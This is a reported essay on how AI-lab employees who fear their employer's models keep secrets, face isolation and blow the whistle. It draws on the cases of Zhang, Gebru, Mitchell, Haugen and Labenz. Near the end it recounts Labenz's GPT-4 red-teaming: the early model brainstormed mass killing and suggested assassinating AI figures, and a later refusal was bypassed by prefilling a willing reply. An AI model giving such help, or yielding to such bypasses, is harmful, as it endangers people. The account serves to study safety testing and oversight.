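# Secrecy and isolation among employees who think their employer's AI is dangerous

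## What employees keep secret, from whom, and why

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some people who build or test those models have come to believe that the work endangers the public. Some expect criminals to use a model for cyberattacks or weapons, and others think a company will eventually lose control of one. Their employers do not entirely disagree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A worried employee may therefore agree with the boss that AI is dangerous but disagree about how fast to develop it and how much to tell outsiders.

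Karl Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that advises employees who think their employer's AI is dangerous. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he guessed that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems.

A dissenter is an employee who objects to the employer's conduct. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Many worried employees are neither, because they have not yet said anything. They may be keeping secret the employer's confidential information, their own belief that the work is dangerous, or a plan to report or resign. An employee can have one of these secrets without the others. For example, an engineer with no worries still cannot describe an unreleased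 model over dinner, and someone can think the whole industry reckless without knowing any trade secrets.

### The employer's information

Everyone at a frontier lab keeps some secrets about their work, whether or not they are worried about its AI. They are usually bound by a confidentiality agreement, a contract that forbids them to reveal the employer's non-public information to anyone outside, including partners and old friends as well as journalists. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees, told TIME in 2024 that the leading labs define confidential information so broadly that speaking publicly about safety becomes risky.

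Compartmentalisation, which limits what each employee may know, also keeps colleagues from discussing their work freely with one another. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined the company in May 2024 and stayed about a year, called it "a very secretive place" and wrote that he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company ran almost entirely on the chat program Slack, which it split into several workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. He attributed the secrecy to outside scrutiny, and said he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to its own staff.

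French-Owen left without a quarrel and called the year one of the best moves he had made, so his account is a fair guide to the ordinary secrecy that applies to people with nothing to report. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview with Koch, remembered French-Owen as saying that he often could not tell the man next to him what he was doing. French-Owen's essay does not go that far, and it also describes teams that lent each other engineers overnight and executives who regularly joined in on Slack.

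He wrote that safety at OpenAI was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics, and that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. Many people worked on safety systems, he said, mostly against practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power. He added that OpenAI published little of this work and should publish more. When so little is published, a worried researcher who sees an alarming test result may have no way to learn whether another team is already dealing with it.

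The strictest form of compartmentalisation at OpenAI was called "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025), relaying *Financial Times* reporting, describes projects whose code, data and even conversations stayed within a cleared team. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the newspaper, but added that the company later began to clear more people for the particular things they needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* reports that staff working on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance. OpenAI said the measures were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident.

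One argument for this secrecy is the risk of theft by rivals. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that confidentiality also protects safety work. He was writing when current and former employees signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. In a post that TIME quoted, he wrote that safety work needs a foundation of trust in which "everyone we work with has to know we will keep their confidences". Koch's impression from conversations was that secrecy also leads to leaks. He said that staff who cannot find out what is going on, and who distrust the internal channels, go to the press, and the company then restricts information further. He called part of this account hearsay.

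### The belief that the work is dangerous

In 2026, employees who thought their employer's AI was dangerous often had colleagues who agreed, and it was mainly the public that did not know about their fears. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in public that September, one colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times reported similar talk at OpenAI, Meta and Google, in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some employees had taken their fears to top executives and asked for a pause. Two months later, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous to release'* (2026) relayed an Axios report, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the strongest models could safely go on general release.

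Speaking frankly is easier at a private dinner than in a meeting, however. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves during meetings because they feared damage to their reputation. The two findings are compatible, since a person can be frank in an encrypted chat with people who agree and say nothing in front of the manager who writes their performance review.

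Contracts can stop employees from sharing opinions as well as facts. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public information. Until an outcry in 2024, OpenAI tied such a clause to departing employees' vested equity, the company shares or rights to shares that they had already earned through length of service. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth About AI*, reported growing frustration at DeepMind in London, where many employees had signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of being hired. Dozens came to a discussion group that colleagues had organised about the clause, according to *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите от изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian summary of the underlying *Washington Post* story. Nobody was sure that Google would enforce the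 clause or legally could, but one employee thought this didn't matter because its purpose was to frighten people.

Employees can tell a partner or friend that they are frightened without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but if the reason is an unpublished test result, the agreement may well stop them from explaining it. The listener then has to respond to the fear without knowing the facts behind it. French-Owen noticed that people who heard where he worked already had an opinion of the company, which was a further obstacle.

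Some employees keep quiet because they doubt their own judgment, even when the employer does nothing to silence them. Koch said that roughly half of the respondents in AIWI's survey of lab employees had little confidence in their ability to judge how serious a risk was. One feared turning minor issues into major crises. Koch gave percentages but not the number of respondents, so the figure is weak evidence. Perhaps more telling, a senior member of a lab's safety staff told him that this inability was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower. Koch wondered whether they work on better-defined problems, but said his sample might be too small to show anything.

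### A plan to report or resign

Employees who have decided to act on a belief that their employer's AI is dangerous usually have more reason to hide the decision than the belief. The first people to hide it from are managers, who can retaliate, meaning harm someone for raising a concern, in ways that range from exclusion from meetings to dismissal. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. It also examined what had held these people back beforehand. At least 13 of the 30 had feared retaliation, and at least 14 stood to lose social standing. The sources were often unclear, so both numbers could be higher, but they suggest that the opinion of one's peers matters about as much as the employer's power to punish.

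That is also a reason to keep a plan from colleagues, and the risk of discovery is another. In a 2026 collection of cases, AIWI recounted a press report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT that could access internal Slack messages, email and documents. According to the report, the team compared news articles containing leaked information with that material to see which employees had had access to the information. A careful employee who knew of the report would be unlikely to mention a plan on a work account, even to a friend.

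Employees may also keep quiet out of consideration for others. A colleague who hears of the plan must hide it too, and may later be asked who knew. A partner who hears of it also worries about income until the decision is made. These motives are easy to infer but harder to document, because people rarely explain afterwards whom they chose not to tell.

### Three places to take a concern

Internal reporting goes to someone in the organisation, such as a manager, a compliance office or the board. External reporting goes to a government body, normally the industry's regulator. Public reporting usually means going to the press, but *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* defines it to include disclosure to anyone outside both the company and the relevant government bodies. Taken literally, this definition puts asking a friend for advice, the conversation that would most relieve the employee's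 isolation, in the same category as leaking to a newspaper.

Most people who report a concern start inside their organisation. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for their tips had first tried to settle the matter internally. Beri and Baker found a lower share in the famous cases they studied, where exactly half of the first reports were internal. By the last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. Labenz described the three channels as steps to be taken in order. Koch agreed that employees see them that way, but pointed out that the law does not always require it, since European Union rules allow a person to go straight to the public in some circumstances.

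The first step toward whistleblowing comes when an employee mentions a worry to a manager who does not share it, then takes it one level up. Nobody involved would call this whistleblowing, and Koch said that earlier AI whistleblowers frequently had not seen themselves as whistleblowers at that point. But the manager may already resent being bypassed.

### When nobody has broken a rule

Employees may be unsure whether the law protects their reports, as well as which channel to use. Much whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, and few laws restrict what an AI developer may build. "There are no rules about a lot of the potentially dangerous stuff", Kokotajlo told TIME.

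Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors, but a routine internal test shows that users who get around its safeguards could make it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its employees think anyone could evade, and misdescribes the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who quietly took the results to a government agency and was fired for it might have had no legal remedy under US law as of mid-2025.

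That example is fairly easy because there is a test result and a false statement to point to. Many of the fears in this field concern models that do not exist yet. A bill before the US Congress in 2025 would have protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even where nobody had broken a law, but Bullock and Arnold thought it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. So an employee who thinks that a model two generations away may escape human control has no offence to name and perhaps no document to show. If they told the board, they might be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense of the word, but they cannot work out alone whether the law would treat them as one, and they may be afraid to ask the specialists who could help.

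### Isolation from others and withdrawal by choice

Some of the loneliness in these cases comes from ostracism, which means being ignored or left out by people one used to deal with. A manager might drop someone from meetings, or former teammates might stop answering messages. Ostracism counts as retaliation when it punishes a person for raising a concern. Compartmentalisation also isolates employees from one another, but it applies to everyone and isn't a punishment.

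Other employees withdraw of their own accord. They avoid friends who will ask about work, or stop speaking in meetings. The reason can be harmless. French-Owen kept fairly quiet about having joined OpenAI in case the job did not suit him. More often, employees withdraw under some pressure. One respondent to AIWI's survey, in Koch's rewording, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using the official channels. If that person then says nothing, they are hardly choosing freely. Someone who has left a lab may also mistake old colleagues' silence for ostracism when the colleagues are only afraid of breaching a contract.

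### Who leaves a record

The evidence comes from memoirs and personal essays, interviews, testimony to legislatures and courts, news reporting and a few small surveys. Personal accounts are the best source on health and friendships, but their writers chose what to include, often with a contract in mind. Of the 22 cases in AIWI's collection, 16 reached the public through journalists without a name attached. Anonymous reports like these are weaker on how speaking out harmed a person, because the details that would show it are often the ones that would identify them. AIWI invited the named people to comment, but not all replied, and it did not ask the companies to corroborate anything.

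Surveys could reach employees who never speak publicly. AIWI runs an anonymous one with Coventry University for staff at six companies, and every question is optional. Its announced subjects include the concerns employees might raise, how they evaluate those concerns, the barriers to speaking up and the channels for doing so, but not sleep, marriages or friendships.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns employees who said nothing. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, and acknowledged that everyone in the sample had managed to report. Cases that nobody reports rarely become public. To compensate, they collected information on colleagues who had known and kept quiet, but found it too sparse and imprecise to release. An engineer who worried for three years, told nobody and then took a job elsewhere would appear in these sources, at most, as an anonymous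 survey response.

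## Open and secret dissent at Facebook and Google, 2018–2021

Four women who objected to their employers' conduct at Facebook and Google are among the best-documented dissenters from the years before ChatGPT. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, complained openly inside the company about politicians who used fake accounts to mislead voters. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a Google research team on the ethics of AI, objected openly to how managers had treated a paper on large language models, the technology behind later chatbots. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, first complained to her managers and later secretly copied thousands of pages of documents.

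None of the four women was warning that AI might escape human control. Haugen dismissed such warnings as "the hype machine" in an interview for WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023), and said social media was the urgent problem. The four cases are still relevant to the later ones at frontier labs because the women differed in how much they hid and from whom.

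### Sophie Zhang, who complained to everyone

Zhang worked at Facebook from 2018 to September 2020, on a team that dealt with fake likes, shares and comments. She told Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower*, that when she joined she said openly that she did not think the company was making the world better and that she wanted to fix it. In her spare time, and with her superiors' knowledge, she began to check whether politicians were using fake accounts. In Honduras she found that an employee of the president was running a large network of them and making little attempt to hide it.

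She took this to her manager, her manager's manager, the threat intelligence team and many of the teams that policed abuse. Everyone agreed that it was bad, but they could not agree whose job it was, and almost a year passed before anything happened. The difficulty was getting the company to act, not fear of speaking up. Zhang told Popovich (2021), in *I tried doing everything I could within the system*, that Facebook widely accepted internal dissent, and she managed to brief a vice-president although she was a junior employee. She told Ortutay that whether the company did anything depended on "how much I yelled". According to Engadget's *Former Facebook employee exposes its inability to stop misinformation*, she usually had to post on the staff message board because the proper channels had not worked. Center for Humane Technology's *A Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), which summarises a long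 interview with her, suggests that a habit of listening to the loudest voices may partly explain the inaction.

This arrangement made Zhang feel responsible for what happened in dozens of countries. If Facebook chose which cases to deal with based on how hard she pushed, every case she let drop was her decision. In the farewell memo she posted on her last day, she listed Iraq, Indonesia, Italy and El Salvador among the places where she had made such choices. She thought each choice probably had little effect, but wrote that she had been the one who decided not to push harder, and that "I have blood on my hands by now." A manager had once joked, meaning it kindly, that most of the world outside the United States was the Wild West and that she was its part-time dictator. She cited the remark in the memo as an example of the pressure she was under, according to the podcast interview *How to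 be a whistleblower with Sophie Zhang* (There Are No Girls on the Internet, 2021).

She had told her managers and the teams that dealt with abuse what she had found, so her guilt did not come from hiding anything. Few people there treated it as their problem. She blamed the company's leaders rather than these employees, who had their own jobs to do and listened to their managers.

Her managers supported the extra work at first, she told Ortutay, but "gradually they lost patience with me". Rappler, summarising the *BuzzFeed News* report that made the memo public, wrote that the company ordered her to stop concentrating on political cases. Engadget wrote that it threatened to dismiss her if she continued. In the podcast, she said that in the second half of 2019 her reviewers decided not to count work her manager had not assigned, which left her rated as underperforming. Then the pandemic came,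 and both her mental health and her work suffered. Facebook's policy for the first half of 2020 was to rate everyone as exceeding expectations, but she said the company excluded her because she had already been underperforming.

It is hard to tell whether this was retaliation. Zhang knew people who thought so, but said that she could not read her managers' minds, and she conceded that Facebook had hired her for one job while she was trying to do two. The extra work was how she acted on her concern, so a manager who gave her no credit for it may have been punishing her for raising the concern, or may only have wanted the assigned work done.

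The same double workload also damaged Zhang's personal life. "I stopped meeting friends and became obsessed with my work," she told Ullekh NP (2022), in *Social networks care about India only as much as Union Carbide cared*. Her girlfriend left her because Zhang had, as she put it, "ruthlessly prioritised" her work. Zhang had no time for her girlfriend or her friends, but she did not describe hiding anything from them. An employee can therefore become isolated over a concern that everyone around her is free to discuss.

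### The farewell memo

When Facebook fired her, Zhang offered to stay on as an unpaid volunteer until that autumn's elections were over. The company offered her about $64,000 in severance on condition that she sign a non-disparagement agreement, and she refused. As she remembered it, the agreement was so broad that she would technically have broken it by saying the site was down.

Zhang wrote the memo of nearly 8,000 words between midnight and eight in the morning, slept for four hours and posted it on the internal network, where departing employees customarily left a goodbye message. Colleagues sent kind replies, but she was careful about how much to read into them, because most of the early ones came from people who could not yet have finished reading, and anyone glad to see her go was unlikely to tell her.

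Facebook removed the post within hours, then phoned Zhang to ask her to take down a password-protected copy on her own website. She said she would if the internal post was restored. The next day she learned that her site was offline, and a few days later she lost the domain too. The Conversationalist (2021) reported that Facebook had pressed the hosting company to delete both. Staff protested, in what Zhang called a "giant internal employee uproar", and the company restored an edited version of the post the following week. By her account, the company explained that the memo had linked to sensitive internal documents stored outside its control. Her colleagues were defending her right to be read, and no account mentions anyone resigning over her dismissal.

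Ortutay wrote that Facebook did not dispute the facts of her story but tried to play down their importance. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities, and that its specialised teams had already taken down more than 150 networks of coordinated fake accounts.

Zhang was open about her concerns, but she hid a meeting with the *Guardian* reporter Julia Carrie Wong in Oakland in 2019, about a year before her dismissal. She did not plan to go public then, but she worried that she was the only person who knew certain things and that the knowledge would be lost if a car hit her. Wong promised not to use the material while Zhang was able to speak for herself. Zhang left her phone and other devices with friends, who agreed to tell anyone who asked that she had spent the whole time at their house with their cats. She also wore a dress, which she hardly ever did,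 so that an acquaintance who saw her in the street would assume she was on a date. She later laughed about these precautions and called them paranoid.

*BuzzFeed News* published extracts from the memo in September 2020 over her objections, and she came forward under her own name in April 2021. By then, someone had told her that she was the former employee the leadership hated most. She described herself as an introvert who disliked attention, and her greatest fear had been having a panic attack on live television. She had asked for help with publicity and been turned down. She did not expect a major social-media company to hire her in her field again. She told Ullekh NP that she could afford this because she had savings and a home, while people she knew kept quiet because of mortgages and work visas.

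### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

By late 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors had finished *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. It discussed their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, sharply criticising the company's treatment of the paper and its record on diversity.

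Google says that it accepted Gebru's resignation and made it effective immediately because parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline, ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's bar for publication. Members of Gebru's team disputed this and argued that the company had not applied such rules to others.

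Gebru received much more support from colleagues than Zhang had. Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other outsiders signed an open letter in protest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said a week later that he was sorry the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company, and promised a review. He did not say that Google had been wrong to part with her.

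Far fewer employees left than signed in support of Gebru. Signing carries little risk when thousands of others sign, and it may comfort the person it supports, but it does not restore that person's job. David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned in early 2021 and said that Gebru's exit had ended his wish to work there. Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, also resigned, citing the company's treatment of Gebru and of a Black recruiter. Samy Bengio, the senior research manager to whom Gebru had reported, announced his departure that April, but his farewell note did not give her case as the reason. Two more members of the ethics team, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, left in 2022 to join the research institute Gebru founded.

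Mitchell's case mixed open and covert action. She defended Gebru in public and criticised the company's explanation. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her account, and Axios reported that she had been using a script to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Google fired her five weeks later, saying a review had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's supporters saw retaliation against someone who was collecting evidence for a colleague. Both explanations could be true, since an employee may break a security rule to document a grievance, and an employer may enforce the rule more eagerly against a critic. When the stochastic parrots paper came out in March 2021, it listed her under the easily recognised pseudonym "Shmargaret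 Shmitchell".

The Verge reported in March 2021 that after Gebru's departure, she and people who had defended her faced persistent online harassment, some of it from anonymous accounts. Her team at Google lost both its leaders in under three months. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described the episode as part of a pattern also seen at Meta, Facebook's parent company. A company hires idealists to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their budget. When some of them speak out, it dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everybody's responsibility. The open letters and Google's statements cover the paper, the process and the treatment of Black women at the company, but contain very little about anyone's sleep, family or friendships. The personal harm to Gebru and Mitchell is therefore less clear than the harm to Zhang.

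### Frances Haugen, who told her mother

Haugen also dissented openly at first. She joined Facebook in June 2019 to work on political misinformation in countries where the company had no outside fact-checkers. In her first three months she raised many concerns, which her manager and longer-serving colleagues always discounted, according to TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen’s Decision to Take on Facebook*. When she told an engineering manager that her team of new hires was wrong for the job, he said she should not be so negative.

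Haugen told WBUR that safety staff who learned that people might die because of an unsolved problem could quit, or stay and do what they could without enough resources. She saw that colleagues who stayed often burned out. This fits Zhang's experience, although Haugen was speaking generally and named nobody.

When the pandemic began, Haugen worked from her parents' home in Iowa City for about six months. They talked every day, and her mother, Alice, a former professor who had become an Episcopal priest, remembered her specific worries about ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Haugen told TIME that what she was learning at work "was really tearing me up inside". She thought most whistleblowers are hurt by carrying secrets that affect other people's lives, with no way to resolve them. She had an outlet, and said that "having someone you can agonize to, over and over again, is the ultimate amenity."

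These conversations took place before she had any plan to leak. She did not decide to act until December 2020, after she had moved back to San Francisco and Facebook had broken up her former team, civic integrity. (Facebook said it had spread the members across the company to increase their influence.) During the months that she credits with keeping her steady, she was sharing a belief, and some of the information behind it, with a person who had no connection to the company. Under a strict reading, a confidentiality agreement might have forbidden part of that. She said that when she made the decision, she was "in a pretty good place" and not in a crisis.

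### Ten months of secrecy

Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had approached Frances Haugen, and she replied on the day the team was dissolved. She kept this secret for about ten months, the first five while still a Facebook employee, until she appeared on television in October 2021. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), a transcript of a conversation between the two, is the fullest account of this period.

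She was frightened early on. Before she joined, friends who worked in security had warned her that foreign governments would take an interest in her devices and that she should assume someone was watching. By the time she was writing to Horwitz, she worked on counter-espionage at Facebook alongside former FBI agents, whom she liked very much. Each time she sent a message, she wondered who might be reading it, and several times she nearly gave up. Horwitz was frustrated that she was hard to reach and sometimes silent for long periods. He later admitted that he had probably not appreciated the strain she was under.

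Haugen was also careful with friends. Shortly after the team broke up, she told Leslie Fine, a startup adviser she had known since 2014, that she wasn't sure she was having the impact she had joined Facebook to have. According to The Nation Thailand's *The education of Frances Haugen* (2021), Fine did not realise until much later that Haugen had given up on changing the company from inside. The following summer, Haugen telephoned Fine and told her about the journalist and the documents. Fine recalled that Haugen was scared the disclosures would end her career and that her parents, friends and former co-workers would suffer for them. Fine reassured Haugen that she had thought it through.

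In March 2021 she moved to Puerto Rico, partly because warm weather eased her nerve pain from an earlier illness. Facebook's human-resources staff then told her she could not work from a US territory, and she resigned in May, which gave her a few weeks to finish. Horwitz flew out, and she searched the staff network for documents far outside her own work. In *Book Review*, a review of her memoir *The Power of One*, Wunsch (2025) writes that she photographed her screen thousands of times with her own camera because she feared the company could detect screenshots. Horwitz remembered that she expected to be caught "basically every morning". When the internet went down briefly, she assumed Facebook had found her out. She called the last couple of months incredibly hard. She thought the record was still incomplete and that nobody would get another chance to make one if the company caught her.

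Haugen remained under strain after she left Facebook. Horwitz had told her the first stories would appear within a month or six weeks, but they took four months. People warned her that she would go to prison, citing Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, though Horwitz thought the comparison was absurd for someone with no security clearance. She did not know how to choose among the lawyers and advisers who offered to represent her, and said that in the end "I got really left alone". She had media training only five days before she filmed her television interview. In mid-July, when she could explain her situation to very few people, her partner slipped in a shower and suffered bleeding in the brain, which left him irrational and belligerent for a month. She called it one of the hardest points of her life.

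Haugen decided to go public only in August, after her lawyers convinced her that Facebook would work out who she was and name her at a time of its choosing. Much of what she had dreaded did not happen. She told WBUR that no private investigators or angry strangers turned up, and she half-seriously credited Puerto Rico, since anyone who wanted to shout at her would have to buy a plane ticket. But she did find public life stressful. In *Book excerpt*, a passage from her memoir, Haugen (2023) describes using breathing exercises to calm herself at President Biden's State of the Union address in March 2022 as her anxiety kept rising.

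Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that most employees did not recognise the "false picture of the company" in the coverage.

Haugen's statements about her state of mind call for some caution because she made most of them after the disclosures had succeeded, while she was campaigning and, later, promoting a book. Wunsch found few personal details in the memoir, which mentions a second marriage but includes little about the husband. The interviews are more useful here, particularly the one with Horwitz, who had witnessed some of the events and added his own memories of the strain she was under.

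### What secrecy did to her colleagues

Haugen found the documents by tracing the careers of colleagues she admired on the safety teams, many of whom had left in frustration, and collecting their slide decks, research briefs and proposals. These colleagues broadly shared her concerns, but there is no sign in her interviews that she asked any of them for their agreement, and asking would have exposed both her and them.

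The disclosures may have been a relief to some. Horwitz said that many former employees became willing to talk afterward despite their confidentiality agreements, partly because he could tell them he had already seen their work. But Haugen acknowledged that people at Facebook might accuse her of ruining a "golden age" in which staff could read one another's research and collaborate freely. Horwitz replied that employees had already been saying this before she leaked anything. Zhang, too, had noticed the company becoming more closed for fear of leaks, and told Popovich that employees generally judged anonymous leakers harshly.

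Neither Zhang's nor Haugen's account includes the reaction of a named colleague whose documents Haugen took. This gap is important because secret dissent is most likely to damage trust with those colleagues. Haugen's co-workers found out what she had done from the newspaper, so they had no chance to argue with her first, as Zhang's could on the message board.

### Comparing the costs

The three women who dissented openly lost their jobs for it, if one accepts Gebru's account of her departure. Google and Facebook gave other reasons, but all three were out within months of their sharpest conflict with management, as one would expect from the high rates of retaliation that Beri and Baker found in other industries. Haugen kept her job until a rule about remote work forced her to choose, and when she left, the company apparently had no idea what she was doing. Dissenting openly also gave the employer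 time to respond. Facebook could delete Zhang's memo because she had posted it on the company's own system, and Google locked Mitchell's account before she had finished collecting her evidence. Zhang was surprised that Haugen had been able to search so widely without anyone stopping her.

The open dissenters did have colleagues who knew what they were going through, so thousands of people could sign a letter for Gebru, and Facebook employees could get Zhang's memo restored. During the months when Haugen expected to be caught, nobody at Facebook seems to have known what she was doing, so nobody there could comfort or defend her. Her support came from outside the company, first from her mother, then from Fine, Horwitz and eventually lawyers. Some of these people had interests of their own. Horwitz wanted a story, as he and Haugen both acknowledged, and he could not advise her to do anything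 in particular or promise that it would be all right.

Fear of discovery is the harm most clearly caused by secrecy. Haugen describes it throughout her account, while Zhang describes feeling it only on the day she met a reporter. Exhaustion and guilt are less clearly caused by secrecy, since Zhang had both without hiding her concerns, and Haugen saw burnout among colleagues who were hiding nothing.

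Harassment doesn't match the division between open and secret dissent either. Gebru, who had dissented openly, faced a good deal of it, while Haugen, who became much more famous, reported almost none. Bridget Todd, who interviewed Zhang for the podcast, argued that speaking up is harder for women from marginalised groups. She was comparing Haugen, whom the Senate invited to testify, with Zhang, a woman of colour whom some of the press overlooked. Zhang gave more weight to her own dislike of attention and to Americans' lack of interest in countries such as Honduras. She said she was happy that someone better suited to appearing on camera had come forward.

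The two Facebook cases also differed in money and preparation, so it is risky to credit secrecy for Haugen's better outcome. Haugen had profited from cryptocurrency, lawyers represented her without charge, and a public-relations firm helped with her launch. Australian Book Review's *The Power of One* concluded that she had come away relatively unscathed because of the lawyers, journalists, politicians and campaigners around her. Zhang had savings but no such team, and she had been working two jobs through a pandemic. She might have found open dissent easier to bear if, for six months, she had spent every evening with someone who wanted to hear about Honduras.

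## A GPT-4 tester dismissed after consulting friends, 2022

Nathan Labenz, the podcast host who later interviewed Koch, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, months before its release. Unlike the dissenters at Facebook and Google, who knew a great deal about what their employers were doing, he knew very little, and OpenAI would not tell him how it planned to make the model safe. He became alarmed, asked friends for advice and spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI removed him from the project. He later decided that its safety work had been better than he had inferred from its silence.

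Nearly everything known about the case comes from Labenz, who has told the story at least three times. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, recorded about two weeks after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, leaves out the board member and the dismissal. He told the full story in an essay and a podcast episode that November, after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, rebroadcast an hour of the episode and interviewed him about it. He discussed the events again with Koch in 2025.

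### Two months with an unreleased model

Labenz was a customer of OpenAI, not an employee. His company, Waymark, used OpenAI's models to write video advertisements and had a reputation for useful feedback, so in late August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark an early look at a new model that had no public name yet. Within days he preferred it to Google for searches and to a doctor for medical questions. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI invited him onto its red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave so the developer can find its faults.

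Labenz had recently handed over the job of chief executive at Waymark and could drop everything else. In his November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he wrote that he worked 80 hours a week for two months, "almost entirely alone". He counted about 30 testers, only half of them active. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen testers for *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article, and reported that they had spent 10 to 40 hours each. At the pace he describes, Labenz spent more than 600 hours.

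The first version of the model did whatever Labenz asked, including brainstorming ways to kill as many people as possible. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and named some. OpenAI said it expected a later version to refuse such requests. That version refused the plain question about killing people, but answered it once Labenz had typed the first few words of a willing reply. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the problem, so he sent them screenshots.

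He did not think GPT-4 was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and he told OpenAI that he supported its release. He was worried about the next model, because the technology had improved enormously while the controls he had seen barely worked.

### Questions without answers

Labenz asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before release, whether there was a timeline, and how OpenAI would control a more powerful successor. Staff assured him that they would not release the model as it was and that they had a plan for later ones, but said they could not describe it. He explained that he only wanted to know whether a reasonable plan existed, not how the model was trained or how large it was. In the episode that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast, he paraphrased their answer to his co-host as saying that testers were there to test and "everything else is total lockdown". Everyone was friendly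 about it, but he said in March 2023 that the no-comment policy "made me a little crazy".

The company could have given Labenz these answers whether it had a good plan or no plan, so its silence was weak evidence of either. But he had just watched a safety measure fail within minutes, and he began to suspect that the company's effort was negligent.

OpenAI had reasons for secrecy beyond protecting its methods. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model, describes a fear that news of a powerful system would set off a race in which developers neglected safety. Forecasters OpenAI hired predicted that a quieter launch would reduce this risk. Labenz took the argument seriously but found it odd in his own case, because he would have to keep quiet about his worry that AI was getting out of hand in order to avoid making the problem worse.

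It was also unclear whether he had promised to keep quiet. He told Koch that OpenAI had not asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement when he joined the red team, which he put down to sloppiness. He said there was some debate about whether he was bound by one anyway. He knew, however, that the company did not want him to talk.

### Friends, a board member and a fellow tester

Labenz told his contacts at OpenAI that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone beyond them. They neither encouraged nor forbade it. In the 2023 account he had not yet decided whom to tell, while in 2025 he remembered saying that he would go to the board. In both accounts he hid much less from OpenAI than Haugen had from Facebook.

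He did not seriously consider going to a regulator because he had no idea which one would understand the problem. He thought about the press but did not know whom to trust. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, choosing people who might know of some reason to relax. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but nothing reliable. They agreed that the gap between the model's power and OpenAI's control over it was worrying, and advised him to speak to the board and not to go public.

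This advice probably improved his decision. He told Koch that he might have gone to the press if he had decided alone, which he now thinks would have been wrong. The advice was less helpful for estimating the danger, because his friends knew little about OpenAI's safety work except what he told them. Their agreement was therefore not independent confirmation. Only people inside the company could have told him what else it was doing.

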